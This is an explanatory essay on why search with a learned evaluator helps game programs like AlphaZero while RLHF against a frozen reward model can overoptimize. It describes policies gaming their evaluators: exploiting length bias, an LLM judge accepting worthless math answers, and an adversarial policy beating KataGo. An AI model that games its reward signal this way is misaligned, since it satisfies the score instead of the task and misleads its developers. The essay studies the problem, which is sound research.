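# Why search helps game engines while training against a fixed reward model can fail

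## How game engines and language-model training use a learned evaluator

A learned evaluator is a function, nearly always a neural network, that takes a game position or a piece of text and returns a number for how good it is. Game programs need one because they cannot play every line out to the end. Language-model developers need one because human judges are too slow and expensive to grade every training output. In both cases the number is only an estimate, and a second procedure selects whatever scores high.

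More of that selection usually helps a game program. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, plays better the more time it has to search with its evaluator. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) showed this by varying the thinking time per move. KataGo, a publicly available Go program of the same general design, plays like a top European professional without search and is superhuman when it simulates 4,096 moves per turn, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023).

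In language-model training, optimizing against a learned evaluator can make the results worse. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write summaries that a learned evaluator scored highly. Light optimization produced summaries that people liked better, but under heavy optimization the evaluator's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. Game engines also optimize against an imperfect evaluator. It is not obvious why this helps them but can harm language models, and the answer depends on details of how each system works.

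### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero has a single neural network with two outputs. For a position s, the policy output p gives each move a probability, and the value output v predicts the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). A network that predicts the result is called a value network, even if it shares its weights with the policy, as it does here. Training starts from random weights and the rules of the game, then repeats the following round.

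1. From the position on the board, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of possible continuations. Each visit is one pass down the tree to a new position. At every step of the pass the search favours moves with few visits so far, a high probability from the policy output (the policy prior) and a high average value in the positions beneath them. The value output scores the new position, unless the game has ended there, in which case the rules do. DeepMind allowed 800 visits per move in training.
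2. The visit counts at the root become a new probability distribution over moves, π. The program draws its move from π, then searches and moves for the other side in the same way until the game ends. This is self-play. A little random noise in the prior at the root makes the program try moves it would otherwise skip.
3. The rules give the finished game a result z, which serves as the label for the positions that led to it.
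4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖². The first term pulls the value output towards the actual result, and the second pulls the policy output towards the distribution that the search arrived at. The last term keeps the weights small.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

The policy output therefore learns to produce immediately what previously took a search of 800 visits. The next search starts from this improved policy, so it produces better training targets for both outputs. AlphaZero's chess training used 44 million games of self-play. In its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over self-play only after winning more than 55% of its games against the old one. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights.

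This loop tends to correct the evaluator. If the value output overrates some kind of position, the search favors moves that lead to it, the program reaches it and loses, and the next update lowers the estimate. This only corrects mistakes that come up in self-play, and only if the opponent, which is the same program, can exploit them.

A game engine's weights stay fixed during a match against an outside opponent, yet longer searches still produce better moves. So search cannot be safe in ordinary play simply because the evaluator is learning at that moment.

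### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a language model that has already learned to imitate good examples. In the OpenAI project, these were summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers sampled several summaries of each post and paid people to pick the better of two, eventually collecting more than 64,000 comparisons. The labels are judgements, so people sometimes disagreed. On a subset of the task, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

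The next step turns comparisons into scores. RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that each output y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) points out that the Elo rating system in chess turns a rating gap into a winning chance in the same way. The model's scores have no natural zero, so adding 10 to the score of every output for a prompt changes none of the probabilities.

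The reward model is the network that learns these scores. Stiennon and colleagues took their summarizing model and added a final layer that outputs one number. For each comparison, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the labeler's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred summary 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below, so training makes the scores agree better with the labels.

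Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model, now the policy, to write outputs with a high score. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. The quantity it maximizes is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the policy (no longer the search distribution of AlphaZero), π₀ is the model from which it started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence of π from π₀, a measure, in nats, of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If a policy comes to write only outputs that together had a one-in-a-thousand chance under the starting model, and otherwise keeps their proportions, it has moved log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it stops the policy from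 collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

The penalty discourages departures from the starting model but doesn't rule out any output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the exact solution to the penalized problem. The best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one output scores 5β higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 150. A high enough score will therefore make an output likely however rare it was to begin with, whether or not it deserves that score.

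A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The developer samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the starting model is then log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 5.9 nats for a thousand samples and 10 for 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to plot best-of-n on the same axis as reinforcement learning. KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, though, because reinforcement learning moved much farther from the starting model for the same amount of optimization.

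RLHF mostly works. In the summarization project, people preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation. But RLHF can fail through overoptimization, where past a certain point the score keeps rising while the true reward, which is what the designers wanted the score to measure, begins to fall.

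The reward model is usually frozen while the policy trains, but it doesn't have to be. Stiennon and colleagues describe their steps as a cycle that can be repeated with new comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues kept training the reward model alongside a policy that played Atari games. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model after a set number of PPO updates.

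### Why the highest score is often too high

Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and an analyst estimates each with an independent error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks it should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer’s curse*, and EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces this example from their paper. The gap grows with the number of options. The highest of 10 such estimates averages about 1.5, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in their correction to the paper that the gap narrows when the options differ in true value.

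Gao and colleagues analyze a case where the evaluator's score is the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The expected true reward then rises linearly with the score. The slope is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances, so if the variances are equal, each extra point of score adds half a point of expected true reward. This kind of noise can explain why the true reward is lower than a high score suggests, but not why it would fall as the score rises. In their experiments the true reward eventually did fall, so either the noise was of another kind or something besides noise contributed.

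The argument can fail when some estimates are noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten options. Five are truly worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are truly worth −$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are right on average, yet there is about a 90% chance that one of the bad five will have the highest estimate, which will then be roughly $100. Choosing the highest estimate favors the options the evaluator judges least reliably, and in this example those are also the bad ones.

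Neural networks probably do have uneven errors of this sort. Training reduces error on the training distribution, meaning the positions or outputs in the data, weighted by how often they appear. Elsewhere, the network's accuracy depends on how well it generalizes from similar examples. Optimization then changes which outputs appear. Liu and colleagues point out that a policy can come to favour outputs that were rare or absent in the comparison data, so high accuracy on held-out comparisons does not show that the reward model is accurate on the outputs the policy ends up producing.

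Direct evidence of this comes from MuZero, a later DeepMind program related to AlphaZero that is not given the rules and has to search through a simulation it has learned. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, and measured how well the learned simulation predicted future reward. Its errors grew as the policy being tested differed more from the one that had collected the data. AlphaZero's simulation is exact, so the finding applies only to its value output, and only by analogy.

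A reward model can also make systematic errors well inside its training distribution. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger of the OpenAI reward models preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. A policy can exploit a bias towards length to raise its score without writing better summaries, and the policies in that project did learn to write longer ones. After a correction for length, people preferred the policies' summaries to the human-written ones about five percentage points less often, but most of the improvement remained.

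The effect of evaluation errors also depends on how a program combines its evaluations. Classical chess engines use minimax, which assumes each side picks the move with the best evaluation for it, so the largest error in the tree can reach the root. AlphaZero averages the evaluations in each branch, so overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel. Silver and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why AlphaZero's search works despite the neural network's spurious errors, though they ran no experiment to isolate the effect. Averaging would do little to reduce an error shared by every position in a branch.

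How far a policy can usefully be optimized against a reward model depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model the problem as choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons. They prove that the gain in true reward can grow no faster than roughly √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Increasing M from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further divergence brings no reliable gain and risks overoptimization. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges and much smaller reward models learned from its choices, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

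### Four differences between the two arrangements

| | AlphaZero-style game program | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the candidates | The network that also evaluates them; its policy output suggests moves for both players | A separate policy, which training rewards for high scores |
| Whether the evaluator is still being trained | Yes during self-play training, on new games; no during a match | Usually not while the policy trains, though some projects retrain it |
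| Whether its labels are real outcomes or judgements | Results of finished games under the rules | Judgements about which of two outputs is better |
| How far the optimizer can move | A limited number of visits from the position on the board, with no change to the weights | Many weight updates that add up, with a KL penalty as the usual restraint |

These differences normally occur together, so comparing only AlphaZero and RLHF cannot show which of them matters. Methods that combine features of both are more informative. Best-of-n uses a frozen reward model but changes no weights. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which developers use for mathematics and coding, a program checks each answer, so the language model trains on a signal much closer to the result of a game.

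One explanation for the contrast is that search stays close to the kind of positions the evaluator was trained on. The policy prior directs most visits to moves like those played in self-play, and the value output was trained on the results of such games.

Another explanation emphasizes the separation between policy and evaluator. A policy rewarded by a frozen evaluator's score will eventually find that evaluator's errors, because exploiting them can earn more reward than doing the task.

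A third view is that game evaluators are no sounder than reward models. Its proponents cite KataGo, which loses to an adversarial policy trained only to beat it, in positions that KataGo misjudges. They argue that search looks safe because ordinary opponents seldom look for such positions.

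## The case that search is safe because it stays near what the evaluator knows

Every learned evaluator has errors, but they do harm only when something selects for them. On this view, tree search seldom does, because the policy prior keeps nearly all visits close to the self-play games on which the value network trained. If the search reaches a position that the network overrates, evaluating the positions that follow usually reveals the error. RLHF has weaker safeguards, because its policy can drift far from the comparison data and no lookahead checks the reward model's score for a finished answer.

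### How the prior keeps errors out of sight

At every position in the tree, MCTS follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average of the evaluations found beneath the move so far, and P is the move's prior. N counts the visits to all moves from this position, n counts the visits to this move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for rarely visited moves. It grows slowly as the search visits other moves and shrinks when it visits this one. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual AlphaZero rule for a move that has no visits to average yet, which is to start Q at 0, the value of a draw.

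Suppose c is 1.25 and the program has a sound move, with a prior of 0.6 and a value of 0.55, and a bad move that leads to a position the value network wrongly scores at 0.95. Until the search visits the bad move, this score is not included in the move's total. The total is only the bonus, 1.25 × P × √N, which must exceed the sound move's total of slightly more than 0.55. Ignoring all other moves, a bad move with a prior of 0.05 gets its first visit after about 100 visits to the sound one, and a bad move with a prior of 0.001 gets its first visit after about 195,000.

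In MuZero, as He and colleagues describe it, the constant c grows with the number of visits N, according to c = 1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652). The search therefore tries very unlikely moves sooner than it would if c were fixed.

| Prior of the bad move | Visits before the first try, c fixed at 1.25 | Visits before the first try, MuZero's growing c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 2,050 | 1,800 |
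| 0.001 | 195,000 | 49,000 |

After the first visit to the bad move, the prior hardly protects the program. The move's Q jumps from 0 to 0.95, far above the sound move's 0.55, so the next visits go to the bad move too. If all the positions beneath it also score 0.95, a search of 800 visits that started with a prior of 0.05 ends with about 100 visits on the sound move and 700 on the bad one. In a match AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, so it would play the bad move. With a prior of 0.001, the same search would never have visited the bad move, and the program would have played the sound one.

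The prior therefore protects less as the search gets longer. In this example, an 800-visit search, the length AlphaZero used in training, tries the bad move only if its prior is above about 1.6%. Match searches are far longer. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero a minute per move, and it searched about 80,000 chess positions a second. That comes to about 4.8 million visits, enough to try any move with a prior above roughly 0.02%. At that speed, even the 195,000 visits would take less than three seconds. Low priors can't be the whole reason AlphaZero plays better with more time, because more time lets the search try more of the unlikely moves.

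The protection also weakens when the program is losing. If the sound move is worth −0.1 instead of 0.55, the default value of 0 already makes an untried move look better. The search then first tries the bad move, which has a prior of 0.001, after about 46 visits. A lower default value would avoid this.

### Search as optimization with a penalty

The selection formula began as a hand-made rule, but it turns out to be closely related to the penalized objective in RLHF. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that each new visit goes to the move that would most quickly raise the quantity

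Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ KL(P ‖ y), where λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

Here y(a) is the share of visits that move a has received (counting one extra visit for every move), and |A| is the number of legal moves. The first term is the average value of the moves, weighted by those shares, and the second penalizes departure from the prior. As visits accumulate, the shares approach the distribution that maximizes the expression. If that distribution stayed fixed during the search, each share would end up within (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N) of its value in that distribution, which is 3.5 percentage points for 30 legal moves and 800 visits.

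The penalty weight λ falls as the search goes on. Once the number of visits N is well above the number of legal moves, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so quadrupling the visits roughly halves it. With 30 legal moves and c = 1.25, λ is 0.11 after 50 visits, 0.043 after 800 and less than 0.001 after 4.8 million. In RLHF, developers usually set the weight β in advance and keep it constant throughout the run. The two weights are not directly comparable, because game values lie between −1 and 1 while reward-model scores have no fixed scale. But the penalty in search is weakest in the longest searches, which is evidence against the view that the penalty alone makes search safe.

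The two penalties also run in opposite directions. RLHF averages the log-ratio over the new policy's outputs, which penalizes outputs that the starting model rarely wrote. The search averages over the prior's moves, which penalizes abandoning moves that the prior favored. This difference changes how strongly the optimizer reacts to a high score. Under the RLHF penalty, an option's probability grows exponentially with its score. Under the search's penalty, it is λP/(α − Q), where α is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example, where the bad move has a prior of 0.05 and 800 visits have not exposed the error, the search would still prefer the bad move to the sound one by a little less than 15 to 1. With an RLHF-style penalty of the same weight, the ratio would be about 1,000 to 1.

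A low prior can hide an error in the network's evaluation of a move, because search gives an unvisited move a Q of 0 regardless of that evaluation. RLHF is roughly similar, since training cannot reward an output that the policy never samples. But each update also makes outputs similar to the rewarded ones more likely, so the policy can gradually start to sample outputs that were once too rare to appear. Search during a match can't drift in this way, because the network that supplies its priors doesn't change between moves.

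A single AlphaZero search can stay close to its prior, but the training run does not stay close to its starting point, because each update moves the prior. Nothing in training penalizes AlphaZero for moving away from the random play it began with, whereas RLHF penalizes distance from the original model throughout.

Even within one game, the search need not stay close to the raw policy. A program that always picks a move to which the raw policy gives a probability of 0.6 diverges from that policy by 0.51 nats per turn, or about 20 nats over 40 moves. That is twice the KL divergence of best-of-n with 60,000 samples. It is better to compare a match game with the games that the program played against itself using search, because the value network trained on positions from those games. A match game between strong players probably resembles them in most respects, although the program searches longer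 in matches.

Grill and colleagues also tried replacing the visit counts with the exact solution of the penalized problem, in a scaled-down version of MuZero. With only 5 simulated continuations per move in the Atari game Ms. Pacman, the exact version did much better than the original. The difference nearly disappeared by about 24 simulations, though the exact version was still slightly ahead at 50. The penalized problem therefore seems to capture what makes the search work. But because these experiments did not measure evaluator errors, they cannot show that the penalty works by avoiding them.

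### Tests with MuZero

He and colleagues did measure errors, but in MuZero's learned model of the game, which AlphaZero does not need. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, all in versions without randomness.

The model predicted reward a few steps ahead almost exactly for the policy that had collected the training data. Its errors grew as it predicted further ahead, up to 10 steps in the two control tasks and 5 in Breakout. The researchers also checked every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) from positions in the agents' own play, and found that the model was less accurate away from that policy in all three games and at different stages of training.

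They also tested how well a model saved at one stage of training could judge the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies the agent learned later. A search that avoids unfamiliar actions therefore misses good ones, and it can't rely on the model to recognize them if it does try them.

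The most direct test of this view compared planning under the learned prior with planning under a uniform prior, which treats all actions as equally promising. With the uniform prior and the learned model, planning worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior and enough simulations, planning did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. Early in training on Cart Pole, the model's prediction errors were also smaller on the action sequences that the search explored under the learned prior than on those it explored under the uniform prior.

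A learned prior would help even with a perfect model, because it saves time. He and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the real game in place of the learned model. Except in Breakout, the prior made less difference with the real game, and more simulations closed the gap faster. The prior seems both to make the search more efficient and to keep it away from the model's errors. But these experiments don't directly test value networks, because the researchers replaced the value network's scores with random playouts to isolate the model.

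*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which trained MuZero agents searched with the exact simulator, so any misjudgment had to come from the value network or the prior. Performance held up reasonably well in most tasks when the agents used MCTS with the prior, but it collapsed when they used breadth-first search, which works through all actions in order and ignores the prior. The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban has five possible actions, so five steps of breadth-first search let an agent look at each action once and pick the one with the highest value. Agents that did this played much worse than agents that just followed their policy. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that the value network probably makes its largest errors on actions the policy rarely takes.

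This is good evidence for the view, but breadth-first search does more than drop the prior. It also chooses by the highest estimate, where MCTS chooses by visit counts, and this can itself cause problems when the estimates are noisy. The experiment by He and colleagues changed only the prior, but it tested a learned model. Both experiments support the view, though neither isolates the prior's effect on value-network errors.

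Hamrick and colleagues also found that more search can hurt even with the prior in place. They trained agents on a small version of Pac-Man and tested them in new mazes. Rewards began to fall after 125 simulations per move with the learned model and at 3,125 with the exact simulator. The exact-simulator result resembles overoptimization, because longer searches made the results worse even though the evaluator was frozen and the rules were exact. We would expect this if the prior protects the program only until the search has enough visits to outweigh it. The benefit of long searches in chess and Go therefore needs a further explanation.

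### What lookahead can correct

That explanation is lookahead. The score of 0.95 in the worked example is the network's estimate for one position, and further visits average in its estimates for later positions. Suppose the network would correctly value the position after the opponent's best reply at −0.8 for the program. The first visit to the bad move sets its average at 0.95. If the second visit follows that reply, the average drops to 0.075. With a prior of 0.05 and about 100 earlier visits, the bad move's total is then about 0.29, against 0.62 for the sound move, so the search returns to the sound move after only two visits to the bad one.

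The search may need more than two visits to find a refutation, because it might not try that reply first. But the selection formula steers it toward replies it has not tried. When the search picks a move for the opponent, it scores replies from the opponent's point of view, so a reply that leaves the program at 0.95 counts as −0.95, while unvisited replies still count as 0. The search will therefore usually try the other replies within a few dozen visits, even those with low priors. The overestimate can persist only if the network also misjudges the position after every reply that refutes the move.

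Averaging slows these corrections down. Suppose that 700 visits have returned 0.95 when the search discovers that the bad move loses by force, and that every later visit to it returns −1. The average falls gradually, so the search needs more than 900 further visits before the sound move has the larger count. Grill and colleagues describe the same delay when the search finds a promising new position, which may need many more visits before its promise shows in the visit counts. Averaging protects AlphaZero against scattered errors, but a program that runs out of time shortly after finding a refutation may still play the losing move.

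When a line reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the result and the evaluator is not needed. Commenters disputed how much this matters in response to Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), a forum post that disputes, among other things, that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward. One commenter argued that MCTS, given enough visits, converges on the complete game tree, where the rules score every line and errors in the network no longer affect the result. The commenter saw the network as a cache that only saves the search from repeating work, and pointed out that Go and chess programs using MCTS give up territory or pieces when ahead to make the win safer, because the tree scores whether they win and not by how much.

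Turner considered the network more important. The comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* include the reply that AlphaZero "was still extremely good without the MCTS", so most of its strength must come from the learned evaluation and not from searching to real outcomes. Turner thought a network trained on wins and losses might come to value something that was only correlated with winning in training, such as capturing pieces.

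Real searches are too small for the convergence argument to apply, though it is right in the limit. With 30 legal moves per position, there are about 24 million ways to play the next five moves, counting both sides, and AlphaZero searches about 4.8 million positions in a minute. Most chess games last far longer than five moves, so except near the end of a game, the search mostly replaces the network's estimates with later estimates from the same network. This removes an error only if the later estimates are more accurate. In chess they often are, because a blunder soon loses a piece, which is easy to detect. But if the error comes from a feature that persists through the whole branch, the later estimates will contain it too.

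Turner's observation is consistent with lookahead being important. The policy output is strong without search partly because it learned from the results of millions of searches. According to another comment in the thread, one copy of a frozen Go or chess program can beat another arbitrarily often if it gets a large enough search budget. Both copies have the same weights, so the advantage has to come from lookahead.

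Search during play helps much more on some tasks than on others, however. Of the eight tasks that Hamrick and colleagues studied, only 9×9 Go and the control task Acrobot benefited strongly from it. The contrast with RLHF relies on games such as Go, so the argument for lookahead may apply less generally than the argument for staying close to the prior.

### Errors that search hides

If search is safe because it avoids errors or looks ahead past them, the trained network should still contain them. Grupen and colleagues looked for these errors in three solved games, tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, where they could compare the network's value with the result of perfect play. Their tic-tac-toe program learned to play perfectly from 500,000 games of self-play, with 25 visits per move. They then checked its value output on every legal position.

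The squared error was above 3 on about 4% of positions. The maximum is 4, which means complete confidence in a win when the position is lost, or the reverse. The errors were largest on positions the program had seldom or never visited in training. In many cases the network's policy output picked the winning move while its value output predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training allows this because no term in its loss function makes the two outputs agree.

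Because of search, these errors did not show in the program's results. The same was true of errors in the policy output. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis that contains a version of the study, replays the games without search by sampling moves from the policy output, and finds that play is no longer optimal. Sampling exaggerates the problem somewhat, since it occasionally picks an unlikely move even when the most likely one is correct.

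In tic-tac-toe, search can make up for a bad value output. With four empty squares, there are at most 24 ways to finish the game, so 25 visits can cover much of what is left and use the rules to determine the results. In Go, the end may be hundreds of moves away, so search can do far less to correct an error of the same size.

The two larger games have too many positions to check individually, so Grupen and colleagues steered AlphaZero into unfamiliar ones. They had it play 100,000 games against itself, always making the move its search ranked lowest, and collected positions near the end of the game where the squared error was above 1. They found 10,241 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four, with average errors of 2.63 and 2.36. The researchers selected these positions for their large errors, so the averages don't measure the typical error. It is also unclear how many of the positions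 an opponent could force, because AlphaZero reached them by choosing its lowest-ranked move on every turn.

Grupen and colleagues also measured the disagreement between the policy and value outputs, but that result is harder to interpret. They converted the values of the available moves into probabilities and computed the KL divergence of the policy from them. This conversion makes a certain win only about 7.4 times as likely as a certain loss, so if one move wins and four lose, a perfect policy and a perfect value network would still differ by 0.43 nats. On the selected positions, the reported disagreement averaged 1.41 nats in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 0.98 in Connect Four, and some of it must come from the measure itself. The value errors are firmer evidence because they were measured against known results.

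Broader training reduced the errors. When Grupen and colleagues started each tic-tac-toe game from a random legal position, so that the program saw every position many times, large value errors almost vanished. That method does not scale to bigger games. As an alternative, they sometimes had the program choose moves by its value output during training, and they added rotated, mirrored or color-swapped copies of positions that the network had scored inconsistently. This cut the average error on the selected positions by 55% in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 45% in Connect Four. The view's premise, that a value network is reliable roughly where it has been trained, therefore holds up well. Staying near those positions limits how often the network's errors affect the search, but does not correct them.

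The prior also can't control what a real opponent does. It determines which moves the search considers for both players, but an opponent can play a move to which it gave almost no probability, and the next search has to start from the resulting position. This rarely helps ordinary opponents, because moves that a strong program rates as very unlikely are usually bad. But an opponent trained to find the exceptions can gain a great deal, and the attacker trained against KataGo still wins some games when KataGo searches very deeply.

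## The case that a separate policy will find a fixed reward model's errors

RLHF trains the policy to produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs that score highly by mistake. On this view, that is enough to cause overoptimization even though RLHF has no opponent looking for weaknesses, because the reward model is frozen and nothing corrects its mistaken scores.

### How training reinforces errors

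Each update makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, so the effect of an error depends on its direction. If the reward model underrates some kind of answer, the policy produces it less often and the error soon has little effect on training, although the policy loses some good answers. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the policy produces it more often and the error has more influence on each later update.

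Suppose one answer in a thousand has a flaw that raises its score, and each update multiplies the odds of such an answer by 1.2. The flaw appears in 0.6% of answers after 10 updates, in half of them after 38 and in 98% after 60. In AlphaZero's training, lost games would probably have lowered an inflated value estimate well before then. A frozen reward model is never corrected in this way, so the flawed answers keep their high scores throughout training.

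Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested which errors a policy exploits first. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with another language model judging each answer against a reference solution. The judge sometimes accepted worthless answers. Before training, the researchers measured how often the policy wrote each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted each kind. The policy came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind it exploited was the one with the highest product of these two rates. Using the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified the right kind in only 6.

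These experiments also show that an error can stay harmless. The policy almost never wrote worthless answers by itself, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its earlier training data. Control runs without the planted answers showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Runs on easy problems showed none either, even with planted answers. A worthless answer to a hard problem is often the only one in its group that the judge accepts, so the update favors it strongly. The update favors it less on easy problems, where the judge also accepts many correct answers.

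*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the drift in statistical terms. A reward model usually can't represent the true reward exactly, so its training finds the best approximation for the outputs in the comparison data. Once the policy writes different outputs, a different approximation would be best, but the frozen model keeps the old one. Even unlimited comparisons of the original outputs would not solve this. The problem should be smaller for a reward model that can represent the true reward more closely.

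### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization precisely enough to fit curves to it. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers from the initial policy. The researchers kept 10% for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

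The true reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the change in true reward R follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for n up to 60,000.

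Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the true reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the true reward is βe^(α/β − 1).

As an illustration, take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Samples n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true reward |
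|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| about 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 0.38 |
| about 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

Going somewhat past the peak does little harm. Taking a thousand samples loses only 5% of the best result, but taking a million loses 62%, and taking 24 million leaves the answers no better than a single random sample. The reward model's own score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score would not notice the decline.

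The position of the peak depends much more strongly on β in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the best-of-n peak from 1 nat to about 1.6, but the reinforcement-learning peak from 7.4 nats to 20. This matters because larger reward models had lower values of β. In the reinforcement-learning runs, Gao and colleagues could treat α as the same for every size of reward model, while β fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. More data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

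Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the true reward. Two sizes are too few to settle whether a more capable policy finds errors sooner.

Reinforcement learning moves farther from the initial policy than best-of-n because each update starts from the previous one. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At equal reward-model scores, however, the two methods' results looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward. Changing the policy's weights lets the optimization go much further, but it therefore does not seem to make each point of score less trustworthy.

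The curves do not show why the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues suspect that β mostly reflects failures outside the training distribution. For example, scoring longer answers higher might be right throughout the comparison data but wrong for answers much longer than any in it. β falls as reward models get larger, which fits this explanation, but the experiments did not separate this cause from others.

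### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

Gao and colleagues did most of their reinforcement-learning runs without a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. When they added one, the true reward leveled off earlier in training but was the same at any given KL divergence, so the penalty in effect worked like stopping the training early. It also raised the reward model's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between that score and the true reward. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

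*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely. It treats the reward model's score as the sum of the true reward and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), with a > 0, as t grows. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero, but their true reward is no better than the starting policy's.

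The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of an answer that scores above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score. If the original probability of such an answer was p, the KL divergence from the original policy is about (c/t) log(c/(tp)).

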